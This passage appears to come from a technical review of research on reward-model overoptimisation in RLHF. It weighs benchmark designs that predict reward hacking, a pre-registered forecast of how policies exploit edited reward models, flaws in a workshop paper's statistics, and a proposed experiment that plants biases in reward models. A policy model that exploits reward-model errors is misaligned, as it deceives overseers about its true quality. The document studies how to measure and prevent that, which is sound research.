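Kim and colleagues ran the largest experiment resembling the model-ranking test. They compared how well 16 ways of evaluating a reward model predicted the degree of overoptimisation, γ, in 14 existing reward models. They measured γ, the scaled gap between the proxy and true reward curves described earlier, by scoring 1,024 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems, which required more than 500,000 scores per reward model.

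Each evaluation design asks the reward model to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. The designs differ in where the solutions come from and how many there are. The table shows r², the square of the correlation with γ, for seven designs with one of the two policies:

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring rule | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 by a human | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | correct one must win | 0.032 |
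| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | correct one must win | 0.179 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 1 from a random model | correct one must win | 0.820 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | correct one must beat all | 0.214 |
| 1 rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 from random models | correct one must beat all | 0.915 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | every correct one must beat all | 0.943 |
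| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | share of pairs ranked correctly | 0.892 |

The first row is the design of RewardBench's mathematics section, and it predicted almost nothing. Kim and colleagues draw three lessons:

- Correct and incorrect solutions should differ as little as possible apart from correctness. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and GPT-4o's versions 407, so a preference for one length could pass for mathematical judgement. The OASST reward model scored 95.1% with human solutions but 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote them, and it had the highest γ of all 14 models.
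- Each problem needs several comparisons, because one pair is too easy to get right by luck.
- The solutions should come from many language models. Restyling one solution adds little variety.

They also tested whether γ predicts the quality of the resulting policy. For PPO, r² exceeded 0.7. For best-of-64 on the same problems, the published figures for the policy in the table give an r² of 0.99, but a high value is almost guaranteed because the accuracy of best-of-64 is a point on the true reward curve that defines γ.

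Kim and colleagues caution against making a high correlation with γ the goal. One benchmark design had an r² of nearly 0.9 with γ but 0.74 with PPO results, while another design's r² with PPO results exceeded 0.83. They explain that γ depends on the optimisation method and its settings, so a benchmark built to match it may work only for those settings. Scoring rules that require correct solutions to score higher than every incorrect one suited best-of-n better than PPO.

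The caution is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. The PPO experiments used only ten reward models with one policy and nine with the other. With ten, a 95% confidence interval around an r² of 0.74 runs from about 0.25 to 0.93, so the apparent difference between the two designs may be due to chance.

All 16 designs require labels showing which solutions are correct, so a developer could not compute these measures without true reward. But they show that a small labelled test can predict overoptimisation well. An overlap measure with an r² of 0.3 would be a poor substitute where such labels are available.

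### A forecast that reversed

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, fixed their predictions before running any training. They made eight edited versions of a reward model, each with different preferences for headings, lists, closing summaries and lists of resources. They then trained six starting policies against each edited version and an unedited control, for a total of 54 training runs.

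Their forecast follows the covariance formula for exploitability. Early in training, a policy raises a response's probability roughly in proportion to its score. An edit that changes scores by Δr should therefore change the average reward error in proportion to

average over prompts of the covariance between e and Δr

The forecast used 16 responses to each of 200 prompts. Two of the edits led to runaway response lengths, which left six to compare. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the changes in reward error almost perfectly (ρ = 0.94), but by steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77.

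With six reward models, the exact two-sided p-values are about 0.02 for the early result and 0.10 for the reversal. But the reversal happened again both when the researchers equalised the spread of the scores and when they switched to GRPO. Three replacement reward models trained on real preference data kept their predicted order to step 200.

KL did better than the forecast late in training. In an exploratory analysis, the extra KL relative to the control run had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the late rise in reward error. A later experiment did not support a simple link, since policies that moved further did not lose more true reward.

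The forecast is limited as evidence about overlap measures for two reasons. It uses gold scores to find e, so it needs the true reward on the starting responses. The researchers also measured reward error with the original reward model, which none of these runs optimised, so that they could compare all the runs on the same measure. The outcome therefore doesn't measure how exploitable each edited model is.

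### Pessimism's Paradox

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) compared feature distance and ensemble disagreement in a smaller experiment, reported in the workshop paper *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with DPO at three penalty strengths, then optimised each version against an ensemble of three reward models. They used correct answers on GSM8K as the true reward.

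| DPO penalty β | Distance from reward data | Ensemble disagreement | Measured damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | not stated | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

Feature distance is the cosine distance between a response's features and the average features of the reward models' training data. It fell as measured damage rose, while disagreement increased. If higher values are taken to mean more damage, feature distance would rank the three policies in the wrong order and disagreement would rank them correctly.

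Three conditions are too few to establish either relationship. Two of the six possible orderings of three values give a correlation of 1 or −1, so even a perfect correlation has a two-sided p-value of 0.33. The paper nevertheless reports p < 0.05.

The damage score is a bigger problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide proxy reward and true reward by the size of their starting values, subtract the true result from the proxy result, and add up only the positive gaps. With the weakest penalty, the gap reached −3 million. The formula adds about 0.00000012 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so it would give a gap of about −3 million if the first batch contained no correct answers and a later one contained 36%. After such a start, any later batch with a correct answer would almost certainly have a negative gap and add nothing to the damage score. The weakest penalty could then have the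 lowest damage score only because its first batch contained no correct answers.

The conditions also differ in optimisation effort, because the penalty during the second stage of training increases with β. All three conditions use the same reward models, so the experiment compares starting policies instead of reward models. The paper attributes the damage to responses moving away from the reward data, although its measurements show them moving closer. It also proposes that a stronger penalty lowers the policy's entropy, or variety, but its proof shows the opposite.

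### The smallest adequate experiment

No study published by early December 2026 appears to compare several overlap measures as predictors of reward error. *RewardUQ* leaves out policy training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares 12 metrics across 12 domains with the results of real RLHF training, but those metrics use preference or correctness labels. *Selective Rollout* (2026) compares seven divergence measures by Spearman correlation and AUC, but it tests how well they predict whether an agent's attempts at a task will earn different rewards, not whether those rewards are wrong.

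An adequate experiment needs far more than three or six reward models. With six, a rank correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value is at least 0.89. About 30 models would give an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Some models should have errors on common responses and others on rare ones, because a set with only rare errors would favour measures that respond to rarity. Some biases should be present in all the training labels, so that ensemble members share them.

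Planting biases also makes the errors easier to measure. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores each output with and without a known bias, and the difference between the two scores is the error that the bias causes. Measuring natural errors still requires answer keys or gold models from a different family.

The best-of-n half of the experiment takes little compute, because every reward model can score the same set of responses. For reinforcement learning, the researchers should train against each of the 30 reward models from two starting policies, since Shang and colleagues show that the effect of an error depends on the initial policy. Repeating ten of these runs with new random seeds would show how much X varies by chance. If repeat runs had a correlation of 0.8 with each other, even a perfect measure would have an expected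 correlation of only about 0.89 with a single run.

Wang and colleagues used about 14 GPU-hours per run with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, so training all 70 runs at that scale would take roughly 1,000 GPU-hours. For the response-ranking test, sampling 16 outputs for each of 200 prompts would give 3,200 responses per policy.

Researchers should compute KL, chi-squared, score overlap, feature distance and ensemble disagreement from the same responses, and record the baselines alongside them. They should fix each measure's settings and the analysis before training, as Wang and colleagues did. They should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole reward models, because checkpoints and responses from one run are not independent. With 30 reward models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.5 would run from about 0.17 to 0.73. That is narrow enough to distinguish a useful measure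 from a worthless one, but too wide to choose between two measures that perform similarly.
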